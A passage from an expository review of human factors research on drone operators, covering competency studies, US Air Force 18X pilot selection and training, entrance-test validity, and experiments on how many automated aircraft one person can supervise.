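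Chappelle and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell from the sensor operator study which mental attributes matter most, or whether the people who struggled did so because they lacked these attributes. Interviews cannot answer either question. Finding out whether tests of such attributes predict success is a separate task that requires training records.

### What carries over to civil work

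Most early research covered large military aircraft with crews of several people. Many civil drones are small and flown by one person who keeps them in sight. The review that supplied the definitions above leaves open how far the military findings apply to civil drones, but its sources allow a rough comparison.

Situation awareness and workload management appear in job analyses of both US Army pilots and drone pilots in Sweden. Lercel and Andrews studied Army pilots with more than 250 hours of flying using applied cognitive task analysis, in which experts diagram a task, explain what expertise they used and then fly simulated missions. They found three themes: situation awareness, problem solving and crew resource management (making good use of everybody and everything available to the crew). Albihn interviewed five working drone pilots in Sweden, who stressed preparation before the flight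 as well as workload and situation awareness. Crew coordination naturally matters less to pilots who work alone.

Civil pilots, like sensor operators, must also come back with usable data. Ljungblad and colleagues interviewed ten professionals in five countries and concluded that they were experts in a particular business first and pilots second. They did much of their work before takeoff, agreeing with clients on what to record and checking airspace, weather and obstacles. In a larger survey by Lercel and Hupy, 81 percent of respondents put a focus on safety and quality among their top three competencies, and 43 percent chose skill in collecting and processing data.

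Expert surveys can also fail to show which competencies matter most. In Germany, Schmidt and colleagues drew up 38 competencies with 19 experts and sent them to professional drone pilots. The 88 whose answers they analysed considered all 38 critically important, so a training school could not use this result to decide what to cut from a course. The respondents did, however, distinguish what beginners need from what pilots should practise repeatedly, such as handling emergencies.

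Murphy and colleagues examined the data that pilots delivered from 34 drone flights assessing damage after Hurricane Ian. They found errors, including wrong formats and missing files, in all but three flights. Five flights produced no satisfactory data. The flights with errors were split almost equally between manual and autonomous flying. The error rates cannot be compared without knowing how many flights of each kind there were, but automating the flying clearly did not ensure that the data were delivered correctly. Interviews about piloting could easily miss mistakes in naming and handing over files.

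*UAS Air Carrier Operations Survey* (Williams, Mofle and Hu, 2023), a US Federal Aviation Administration study, asked experts what crews would need for uncrewed air carrier work, from last-mile deliveries to long flights at high altitude. Automation has changed crew members' roles, so the well-studied requirements for conventional pilots may no longer fit. Existing US rules for small drones do not explicitly address air carrier operations, and the survey is meant to inform new rules.

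### When the aircraft flies itself

Hand flying has become less important to the operator's job. In 1998, Biggerstaff and colleagues included coordinating several limbs and judging time to contact among the requirements for "external pilots", who controlled an uncrewed aircraft by hand while watching it from the ground. By 2011, experts consulted by Chappelle and colleagues rated hand-eye coordination as important but not critical for Reaper and Predator pilots, because software handled so much of the routine flying. They considered it critical when a pilot had to fly manually, for instance to get around bad weather or into position for a strike. Chappelle and colleagues expected further automation to shift the emphasis towards processing information, and expected control of several aircraft at once to increase the mental load.

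A ground operator directing Collaborative Combat Aircraft might need almost no manual flying skill. A fighter pilot directing the same aircraft from a cockpit would still need all of that skill to fly their own jet, and would have to meet the new requirements as well.

The existing lists have little to offer on what those new requirements are. Among the nine sources that Williams and colleagues compared, "systems comprehension" and "technical troubleshooting" each appear only once. This is partly because selection lists leave out what training can supply, but it also reflects aircraft whose automation mostly follows a route that somebody has loaded. A task breakdown for an autonomous wingman would probably look quite different. Take an order to search an area for enemy radars:

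- The pilot would need to know which radars and conditions the developers had tested the detection software on, and what the aircraft does when its sensors disagree or the link drops.
- Wording the order would be a skill in itself, because a limit that a human wingman would take for granted may have to be explicit.
- Keeping track of what several aircraft have been told, and of which one has stopped making progress, would lean heavily on working memory and task prioritization.
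- The pilot would also need the temperament to leave the aircraft alone while it is doing well and to overrule it promptly when it is not.

Reaper pilots already judge how far to trust their crewmates. Paullin and colleagues found that pilots differ in how much they hand over to the sensor operator or the mission commander, depending on how far they trust that person with the task. Software is harder to judge in at least one respect, because a colleague who is struggling with a task often sounds unsure, whereas software can label a bus as a missile launcher and display that label in the same way as a correct one.

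Expert interviews are a weak tool for checking a list like this, because experts describe the job as it is, including its faults. The sensor operators' attributes include the physical stamina to sit and stay alert for long periods, and many of the experts in that study complained that the control station was badly designed, with a chair that often caused back pain. Some of the need for stamina therefore comes from the chair. The need to build a spatial picture from flat images may likewise come partly from the displays. The designer of a new aircraft can remove such demands, although a selection officer has to take them as given.

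Researchers can partly get around this by putting experienced pilots into simulations of the future job and repeating the analysis as the software changes. They also have to ask whether the crew will still have the same positions. When the US Air Force studied control of several Predators at once, it expected the sensor operator to take over some of the flying, so the pilot and sensor operator jobs both survived in altered form. A fighter pilot with an autonomous wingman may have no sensor operator. Software could take over the camera work, but sensor operators also told the pilot when something looked wrong.

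## What selection and training data show about who succeeds

Training records, like expert opinion, can help identify what an RPA pilot needs. The US Air Force has given much the same job to experienced cockpit pilots, to officers who had never flown and, on one type of aircraft, to some enlisted airmen. The US Army has used enlisted operators throughout, including on the Gray Eagle, an armed relative of the Predator. These choices amount to a natural experiment on whether a remote pilot needs a cockpit background, but the groups were not randomly assigned and there is no common measure of success.

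### Cockpit pilots, newcomers and enlisted airmen

The Air Force first retrained pilots of crewed aircraft to fly remotely piloted aircraft (RPAs). This left fewer pilots for crewed aircraft, and the service could not sustain it as demand grew, according to Carretta (2013), in *Predictive validity of pilot selection instruments for remotely piloted aircraft training outcome*. In 2008 the chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, drew attention to the shortage. The Air Force initially planned to send 100 graduates of ordinary pilot training straight to RPAs each year, as Nuzzi recounts in *18X hits major milestone*. For the first ten, it arranged a four-week course with 100 hours of classroom and simulator work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First UAV Familiarization Course Nears*.

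In 2009 the Air Force also began training officers who were not pilots, starting with five trial classes of about ten people each. Rio Rosado reports in *Pipeline MQ-9 Pilots step into leadership* that some traditional pilots doubted such short training would be enough. Eight of the ten people in the first trial class passed their screening flights in light aircraft, which Air & Space Forces Magazine noted was the usual rate for ordinary pilot candidates. But a result from ten people is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The Air Force had also chosen its first 20 trainees from more than 70 volunteers, so they were probably better than the average newcomer.

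The new career field got the code 18X. Air Force leaders made it a "rated" field, which gave its members the same status as other aircrew, with wings, extra pay and a six-year service commitment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unmanned Career Progress*.

The newcomers have since had full careers. Two graduates of the third trial class were commanding squadrons by 2020, and one of them told Rio Rosado that 90 percent of the pilots in his squadron were 18X. In 2025 the Air Force first awarded its highest pilot rating, command pilot, to people who had qualified only on RPAs. The rating requires 15 years as a rated pilot and 3,000 flying hours, so nobody from the trial classes could have earned it much earlier.

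This is good evidence that a person can do the job for 15 years, and lead others in it, without having been a cockpit pilot first. It does not show whether 18X pilots are better or worse at it than the pilots they replaced. The rating is based on years and hours, and promotion to squadron commander depends on much more than flying. The two groups also differ in when they served, how the Air Force selected them and how long it trained them, so even a clear difference in their records would be hard to explain.

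In a smaller trial, enlisted airmen trained alongside 20 officers to fly the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft. The training usually took about a year. The enlisted trainees' solo flights in a light aircraft were the first by enlisted airmen since 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Enlisted Solo Flights in 60 Years*. Putting both ranks through the same course is a much fairer test than comparing pilots from different decades. But the Global Hawk carries no weapons, so the trial could not show how enlisted pilots handle a decision to fire.

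The Army's experience is more relevant there, since its enlisted operators do fly armed aircraft. The Army is still adding operators, and in August 2026 it was training about 30 soldiers at a base in Arizona as tactical uncrewed aircraft specialists (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*).

### The 18X course

To qualify for 18X training in 2015, candidates took the same aptitude tests as candidates for crewed aircraft and had to meet the same minimum scores. They also needed a medical examination and psychological screening, in which a licensed psychologist used tests and an interview to look for disqualifying conditions. The psychologist relied on clinical judgment rather than a fixed cut-off score.

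Training starts at Pueblo, Colorado, where students learn to fly a light aircraft. This is the only stage in which they fly aboard an aircraft. The first class to come straight from the Air Force Academy and university officer training spent more than two months at Pueblo, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

They then move to Randolph, a base in Texas, for the instrument qualification course. Its simulator is a cockpit that does not move, modelled on the T-6, the propeller aircraft in which the Air Force trains ordinary pilots. According to *Undergraduate Remotely Piloted Aircraft Training Instrument Simulator (URTIS)*, students use it to practise flying by outside view and by instruments, talking on the radio and following the rules of national and international airspace. A former student who posts as alseides on a pilots' forum remembers about two weeks of classes followed by eight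 weeks in the simulator, taught mainly by retired military aviators. The student says the Air Force more or less copied the course from the T-6 syllabus.

The last stage at Randolph is the RPA fundamentals course, where training shifts from flying to the mission. Students now receive their wings when they finish it. Earlier classes had to wait until they had learned to fly a particular aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Texas Unit Holds First RPA Winging Ceremony*.

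The first newcomers who went on to the Reaper spent six months in the basic course, from the start of training at Pueblo to the end of training at Randolph. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the course could be much shorter than ordinary pilot training because another crew would handle takeoff and landing. That reason is weaker now that distant crews supervise takeoffs and landings themselves.

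After Randolph, Reaper pilots go to a training unit at Holloman in New Mexico and Global Hawk pilots to one at Beale in California. They learn the aircraft there and then train for their squadron's missions. In May 2026 the Air Force announced that the Reaper training units would move from its training command to Air Combat Command, which runs the combat squadrons. IDGA's *How CCA Will Transform Military Flight Training* reports that the move is meant to show students operational conditions earlier.

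The published lengths come from different years, and the course keeps changing. Hawkins, in *RPA Training Next transforms pipeline to competency-based construct*, describes a plan to move away from the T-6 model, which the officer in charge said had "left little flexibility". The Air Education and Training Command instruction governing the course provides for students from the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Coast Guard and foreign forces, but does not apply to sensor operators.

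### What the entrance tests predict

Psychologists use a validity coefficient to measure how well a test predicts success. It is the correlation between people's test scores and their later performance. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Carretta calculated validity coefficients for 139 students in 18X training, of whom 74.8 percent passed. The coefficient was 0.378 for the pilot score from the Air Force's written test for officer candidates and 0.480 for PCSM, a broader score that adds a computer test of basic aviation skills and credit for flying experience. With a sample this size, the true value for PCSM could plausibly be between about 0.34 and 0.60, which overlaps considerably with the range for the written test. PCSM is probably the better predictor, since it includes the written score and other information, but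 the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Carretta also calculated the effect of requiring a minimum PCSM score of 25. The rule would have excluded 12 of the students who failed and raised the pass rate to 80.2 percent, but the percentages imply that it would also have excluded about 11 students who passed. Of the 139 students, about 104 passed and 35 failed. Excluding 12 failures leaves 23, which is 19.8 percent of a class of about 116. That class is 23 students smaller than the original, and only 12 of those 23 had failed. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a failed student costs and how badly the Air Force needs pilots.

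A coefficient from trainees usually understates how useful a test is, because the applicants with the lowest scores never get the chance to fail the course. Statisticians call this range restriction and can correct for it:

r_c = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the coefficient among the people selected, and u is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the selected group's scores. If r is 0.25 and u is 1.5, the numerator is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 and the denominator is √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25), or about 1.04. The corrected coefficient is about 0.36.

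The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that scores and success would have had the same linear relationship among the rejected applicants. Nobody can check this because those applicants never trained. The correction also always makes a test look more predictive when the selected group has the narrower range of scores, so a reader comparing two studies needs to know whether each coefficient includes it.

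Personality tests have predicted training success less well than the job analyses would suggest. Air Force researchers followed 170 officers through the light-aircraft stage and 110 through instrument training. Students who scored higher on openness, the trait of liking new ideas and experiences, tended to do slightly worse on several measures. But after the researchers accounted for aptitude scores, personality did not help predict who would complete the training, although openness slightly improved the prediction of one course grade. Screening out open-minded candidates on this basis would be a mistake, because the pattern may only reflect a rigid syllabus that suits people who like routine.

 

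Chappelle and colleagues, whose job analyses stressed temperament, found a larger effect. Adding personality scores raised the share of trainees they classified correctly from 57.1 to 75.2 percent. Other Air Force psychologists urged caution, because a study that tries many personality scales on a small group will find some that fit the results by chance. Among Carretta's students, 74.8 percent passed, so predicting that everyone would pass would have been right almost as often as Chappelle's method. That makes 75.2 percent look much less impressive, although the comparison is rough because the two groups of trainees were different.

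The weak results for personality may also come from what the studies measured. McHenry and colleagues found that among US Army trainees, ability tests best predicted technical proficiency, while personality tests best predicted effort and leadership. Passing an instrument course depends mostly on technical proficiency, so a trait such as composure might matter little there even if it matters a great deal in a squadron.

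The same problem affects the aptitude scores. The Air Force developed its pilot tests for crewed aircraft, and much of the 18X course copied the training for those aircraft, so it is not surprising that the tests predict who passes. A good training grade shows that a student can learn procedures and hold an altitude, but it is very weak evidence of whether that student will question a doubtful target or listen to a worried sensor operator in combat. Those qualities are also much harder to score. For example, when a crew rightly holds back from a strike, there may be no proof that they were right.

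### Pilots and video game players

If cockpit experience is not essential, gaming experience might be a useful substitute. Operators at a control station use screens and a joystick and feel no movement, as gamers do, and gamers are young and plentiful.

In 2011, McKinley and colleagues tested ten experienced pilots, ten experienced gamers and ten people who were neither. The pilots were no better than the gamers at landing a simulated drone, according to *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*. The gamers beat both other groups at a war game that required quick responses to several incoming threats. The pilots did better on a test of doing several cockpit-like tasks at once, which is arguably closer to a Reaper pilot's normal work.

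With ten people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. So "no better at landing" here means only that any advantage was not enormous.

Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, in *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Operators' Accuracy and Confidence of Decisions* (2017), studied supervision instead of hand flying. Sixty people watched a 33-minute recording of a simulated cargo drone flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. At each of 21 pauses, they had 45 seconds to choose one of three responses, which included leaving the automation in control and taking over by hand. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Two experts on flying drones had agreed on the best answers, and the researchers divided the decisions equally into low, medium and high danger.

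| Group (15 people each) | Correct, out of 21 | Correct at high danger, out of 7 | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with accuracy at high danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pilots nor gamers | 13.5 | 4.1 | 7.0 | −0.10 |
| Gamers | 14.8 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 0.27 |
| Private pilots | 15.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 0.09 |
| Professional pilots | 15.7 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 0.04 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but professional pilots and gamers were significantly more confident than people with neither background. Wheatcroft and colleagues emphasised the results in the last column, arguing that gamers were best at judging when they were right in dangerous situations and might therefore make good supervisors.

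The evidence for that is thin, because the differences in the last column were not statistically significant and each person's correlation there rests on seven decisions. The gamers got no more of those decisions right than the people who neither flew nor played. The gamers were also 22 years old on average, against 46 for the professional pilots, so age could account for some of the differences.

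The study also does not show that flying experience is useless. Professional pilots got about two more decisions right than the people with neither background, a gap of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. With 15 people per group, a real difference of that size would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not.

Wheatcroft and colleagues also concluded that people were more confident when they left the automation in control than when they took over.

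Their figures do not clearly support this. At low danger, confidence scores averaged 39.2 for automated choices and 17.2 for manual ones, but these appear to be sums of ratings. Because the maximum rating is 10, the totals fit only if about five of the seven decisions counted as automated and two as manual. Confidence per decision would then be about 7.8 for automated choices and 8.6 for manual ones. At high danger, the two come out almost equal.

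In a later experiment, 62 pilots with no drone experience flew a simulated drone through an obstacle course. Half of them regularly played action games. The gamers answered an average of 3.7 of six questions about their situation correctly, compared with 2.8 for the others, and took about half as long. Both groups crashed equally often before finishing the questions. Nobody knows whether games had sharpened these pilots' attention or whether people with quick attention enjoy games. This may not matter to recruiters, but it should matter to anyone who wants to use games for training.

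### Entry rules elsewhere

Other forces have set different entry requirements without much more evidence. The US Navy required operators of some uncrewed aircraft, including the Triton patrol aircraft and the Fire Scout helicopter, to be fully trained aviators. That training took several years and cost $1 million per pilot, before any training on the uncrewed aircraft, according to *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)* (Pagan, Astwood and Phillips, 2014). The paper also notes that the Navy had no empirically validated standard for choosing operators. Wheatcroft and colleagues contrasted Britain's RAF, which used professional pilots, with the US Marine Corps, which used enlisted operators.

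Johnsen and colleagues tested serving Norwegian police officers who wanted to fly drones, first on their performance in a drone simulator and then with a set of mental tests. Spatial and attentional abilities best predicted how well the officers flew. Police drones are far simpler than a Reaper, but testing people on a sample of the actual work avoids some of the circularity in the American studies.

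### Who will direct CCA from the ground

Who should get the job is now an open question again for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The US Air Force cleared the first of them for production in June 2026, as Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. The Air Force plans to field at least 150 by 2029, according to IDGA, a company that runs defence conferences.

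Plans for the people are much vaguer. Jim Sears, a retired general who was deputy head of the Air Force's training command and chairs an IDGA conference on flight training, expects pilots to need more mission planning and tactical judgment. He thinks they will develop these skills as they qualify to lead formations and then whole missions. That is plausible for fighter pilots, but it leaves open who will sit at a ground station and what course they will take.

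Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has said that simulations and exercises will be key to building operators' trust in CCA (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Simulators are a cheap way to practice, but they will teach operators the right amount of trust only if the simulated aircraft make the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones.

18X pilots are obvious candidates for the ground job. They already work through a delayed link, supervise automated flight and coordinate with people they never meet. Fighter pilots know more about air combat, which is what CCA are for, but moving them to ground stations would add to the shortage of cockpit pilots that led the Air Force to create the 18X field. Enlisted operators are a third possibility, and the Army's long use of them makes them hard to rule out in advance.

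The existing entrance tests will not show who will succeed, because PCSM gives credit for flying experience and basic aviation skills, and a ground operator who never flies by hand may need neither. The Air Force could learn more by putting fighter pilots, 18X pilots and new recruits through the same simulated CCA missions, in which the software makes some bad decisions, and recording how many of those decisions each group catches in time.

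## Experiments on one person supervising several aircraft

How many aircraft one person can supervise depends on how long each aircraft can manage alone and how much attention it needs when it can't. Researchers have been measuring both in simulators for more than twenty years. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier simulations in which one operator controlled from 1 to 12 uncrewed aircraft. The number varies partly because the tasks differ, since a person who only sets goals can handle more aircraft than one who has to steer them.

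### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can control effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich derived a formula for it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), with ground robots in mind. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

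A robot's full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the operator is busy with it for IT. One robot therefore takes up this share of the operator's time:

IT / (NT + IT)

The number of robots that fit into all of the operator's time is the inverse of that share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If an uncrewed aircraft can search on its own for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of a pilot's attention, it uses a seventh of the pilot's time. One pilot can therefore supervise seven such aircraft, a fan-out of 120/20 + 1 = 7. At any moment the pilot is attending to one aircraft while the other six search on their own.

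Seven aircraft is very optimistic, because the pilot would be busy every second and each aircraft would have to need help exactly when the pilot finished with the previous one. Cummings and Mitchell cite several experiments in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Five of these aircraft would already keep a fighter pilot busy 71 percent of the time, not counting the work of flying the jet.

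Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but changing one often changes the other. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to run into trouble, but this hardly helps if the robot's job is to reach a destination. Distrust shortens neglect time, because people who doubt a robot step in sooner.

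Interaction time (IT) includes choosing which robot to help, working out what is happening to it, planning a solution and giving the order. Olsen and Goodrich thought that working out each robot's situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. This also gets harder as the fleet grows, so the formula overestimates fan-out by treating IT as fixed. Software can point the operator to the robot that seems to need help most, but the operator still has to find out why, and the software may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a security system that always shows the guard the camera with the most movement, which in a windstorm would be one pointed at trees.

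### Time spent waiting

The original formula assumes that help arrives the moment an aircraft needs it. Cummings and Mitchell identified three reasons why an aircraft may have to wait:

- **Interaction:** the operator is dealing with the aircraft but has not yet solved its problem.
- **Queue:** the operator is busy with another aircraft.
- **Lost situation awareness:** the operator has not noticed that the aircraft needs help.

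Interaction time already includes the wait for the operator to solve the problem. The added waiting time (WT) therefore covers only queues and lost awareness:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the earlier example, if an aircraft waits 8 seconds in a queue and 20 seconds for the pilot to notice a problem in each cycle, WT is 28 seconds. Fan-out then falls from 7 to 120/48 + 1 = 3.5, which in practice means three aircraft.

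This formula is more of a penalty for poor service than a strict derivation. Waiting uses up the aircraft's time but not necessarily the pilot's, because the pilot may be helping another aircraft. Queues also depend on fleet size, so a waiting time measured with four aircraft would differ with two. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Most were officers or officer cadets, and none had operated uncrewed aircraft in service. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that called for a new plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time.

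The researchers also compared four versions of the scheduling display, with three people using each. The simplest was a table of text, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third was a timeline that also highlighted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

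Lost awareness caused most of the waiting, averaging 263.7 seconds, compared with 81.5 seconds for interaction and 35.0 seconds for queues. Typically, an operator forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display.

The display that made suggestions worked surprisingly badly in the busier session. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the future schedule and missed what the aircraft needed right then. Each display had only three users, so this could be partly chance, but suggestions meant to help could plausibly do harm in this way.

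Predicted capacity fell by 36 percent even with the most automated display, which put the operator on the loop for weapon release. The experiment measured how long aircraft waited, but not how often operators failed to stop an attack they should have. An operator who never used the veto could keep four aircraft moving efficiently, so a high fan-out is not evidence of good judgment about the use of force.

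### A newer test with up to 15 drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested fan-out with much better displays and automation. Six experienced drone pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed drones moving through a miniature 3D city. In seven-minute sessions, they supervised 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings. The drones planned their own routes. The pilots launched and rerouted them, and took manual control when one lost its GPS position or came too close to something.

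The researchers first estimated fan-out from pilot trials. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 263/24.8, or 10.6. This version of the formula comes from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* and matches the earlier one if the 263 seconds include the interaction itself.

To measure situation awareness, the researchers froze the simulation three times per session, hid the displays and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. They scored the answers against the simulator's record, with 1 as a perfect score. The totals in the second row below are the output per drone multiplied by the number of drones.

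| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pilots' workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The largest fleet covered the most points, but the pilots knew most about their drones when they had only five. The drop in output per drone at 15 may have been due to a shortage of points left to inspect rather than to the pilots. There were only 532 points, and 15 drones covered about 90 percent of them. Olsen and Goodrich had warned about this effect, which they called task saturation.

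Only six pilots took part, so small differences in the table mean little, but the fall in status awareness between 5 and 10 drones is large. This drop supports Cummings and Mitchell's finding that losing track of individual aircraft is a major limit. With five drones, the pilots adjusted routes to finish the job faster, while with 15 they mostly left the automation alone and reacted to alerts. One licensed pilot said of the largest fleet, "15 I only do in a simulator," but thought five would be comfortable in the real world.

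Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound and 5 to 10 drones as the practical range. Even that range is for inspecting buildings, where a pilot who misses a low battery may lose a drone. Someone who has to approve weapon releases needs to know what a particular aircraft is doing and what it has found, so the awareness scores are probably a better guide than the output to how many aircraft that person can supervise.

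### Four hours with little to do

Supervisors can also have too little to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, participants monitored four aircraft, chose areas to search, labelled targets as hostile or friendly and ordered attacks on the hostile ones. The researchers filmed them to see when they were paying attention.

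The participants spent almost half of the time distracted, checking their phones, reading or getting snacks. The simulation needed human input only 5 percent of the time, but most people found things to do in it for 11 percent, apparently to avoid boredom.

If four aircraft together take up 5 percent of a person's time, simple fan-out arithmetic implies that the person could supervise 80, which is absurd. The formula counts the time spent helping aircraft but not the effort of staying alert in between.

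Distraction affected performance less than one might expect. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. The runner-up regularly turned their attention back to the aircraft, just often enough to help the automation when needed. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

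The top scorer was also the person who paid the most attention, so MIT News went too far in presenting the results as a sign that distraction may improve performance. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), an MIT thesis that seems to cover the same experiment, found that people who kept their attention on the task performed better, especially at tracking targets. Attention also declined from hour to hour. A safer conclusion is that some people can cope with boredom by checking in regularly, at least when they have to act on a fairly predictable schedule.

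Hart found that people who kept busy by interacting more with the system were better at finding and destroying targets, but they interfered with the automation's tracking. People with video game experience were worse at destroying hostile targets. This is another reason to be cautious about recruiting gamers as supervisors, since quick reactions may help little during a long, quiet shift.

Conscientiousness was common among the top performers. Cummings told MIT News that conscientious people might suit quiet monitoring work but hesitate when it is time to fire, though the experiment did not test this.

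Researchers disagree about why attention fades. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) contrasts two explanations. Hancock blames the displays typical of laboratory experiments, which bore people and make them feel they have no control, so real workplaces might not have the same problem. Warm and colleagues argue that automation turns operators into monitors and makes lapses more likely, however good the display is. A better control station could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but if Warm and colleagues are, designers also have to give operators tasks beyond monitoring, or air forces have to shorten shifts.

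A fighter pilot directing wingmen during an attack is unlikely to be bored. Boredom is a greater risk for a ground operator watching autonomous aircraft on a long patrol, and that risk could grow as the software improves and needs help less often.

### Fighter pilots with four wingmen

Unlike these participants, the fighter pilots in an experiment funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory also had to fly an aircraft of their own. Seven pilots each flew two simulated missions of 60 to 90 minutes in a next-generation fighter while supervising four CCAs, and the first results were reported in 2025. The pilots had to choose the most suitable CCA to attack each ground target and get away before an enemy interceptor arrived.

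In one mission the four CCAs were identical, with full fuel and a gun, missiles and bombs. In the other they had limited fuel and their weapons varied, so the pilot had to remember which aircraft could do what. Olsen and Goodrich had predicted that mixed fleets would be harder to manage because the operator has to adjust to each robot's abilities. The comparison matters to the Air Force because experienced operators in a 2023 war game preferred a mix of cheap and more capable CCAs.

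Seven pilots are too few for a conventional statistical test to detect anything but a large difference. The researchers could have used a simpler task and recruited more people, but a simple task might leave out the time pressure and competing demands that make the real job hard. They used a Bayesian analysis instead, which combines new data with what earlier data suggested. The rule is:

updated belief ∝ (probability of the new data) × (earlier belief)

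The earlier belief, or prior, came from 13 pilots' ratings in a 2024 experiment by Lyons and colleagues with the same simulator. Suppose those pilots had rated the mixed fleet 0.2 points more demanding and the seven new pilots had found no difference. If both groups' ratings varied equally, each group would count in proportion to its size, and the combined estimate would be roughly (13 × 0.2 + 7 × 0) / 20 = 0.13 points.

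The analysis estimated the difference in mental workload at 0.07. Given the data and the prior, there is a 95 percent probability that the true difference lies between −0.09 and 0.21 (the 95 percent credible interval). Since this interval includes zero, the researchers found no clear sign that a mixed team was more demanding.

This is mildly reassuring, but it depends heavily on the earlier pilots. The new ratings also needed adjusting because a data-entry error gave the pilots a five-point scale instead of the seven-point scale used in 2024. The CCAs started out identical but may not have stayed that way, since they used fuel and weapons at different rates during the mission.

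The experiment also compared only teams of four CCAs, either mixed or identical. It did not test pilots with two CCAs or none, so it cannot show that four is a manageable number. The researchers planned to continue until 16 pilots had taken part, which should make the comparison between mixed and identical teams firmer but will not show whether four is manageable.

### Changes in fleet size and hazards from all sides

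Fleets change size during a mission as aircraft are shot down, run low on fuel or join from elsewhere. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments on these changes, with 16 and 18 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and they had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

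The first experiment used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two from one clip to the next. Compared with when the number had stayed the same, people's difficulty ratings tended to be the same or higher after a small decrease and the same or lower after a small increase. For example, watching 10 drones felt harder after 12 than after 8. Accuracy hardly changed.

The second experiment used up to 24 drones and larger jumps in their number. When the number changed by eight or more, the pattern in the workload ratings disappeared, while accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change mentally resets the operator. They count this as support for their hypothesis about large jumps, but under that hypothesis larger jumps should have caused larger shifts in workload, whereas the shifts got smaller.

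The same pattern of ratings could also arise without any lingering mental strain, because people giving a series of ratings may stay close to their previous answer when the next clip looks similar. The advice to add drones gradually is harmless enough, but seven-second clips are weak support for it. The task also tested only monitoring, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of that, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

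In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), eighteen students and researchers monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone, one at a time, while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. They used screens, a vest that signalled each hazard's position through coded vibrations, or both. For the car, the vest vibrated only on the wearer's back, at a different spot for each direction. For the drone, vibrations on the back gave the horizontal direction, and a vibration on the chest or abdomen meant the hazard was higher or lower than the drone.

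Monitoring the drone was harder than monitoring the car. With screens alone, participants rated their situation awareness at an average of 16.0 for the drone and 21.3 for the car, and they rated their workload higher for the drone with every type of display. But hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions on one level for the car. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the drone was harder to monitor because participants had to think in three dimensions or because they had more places to watch.

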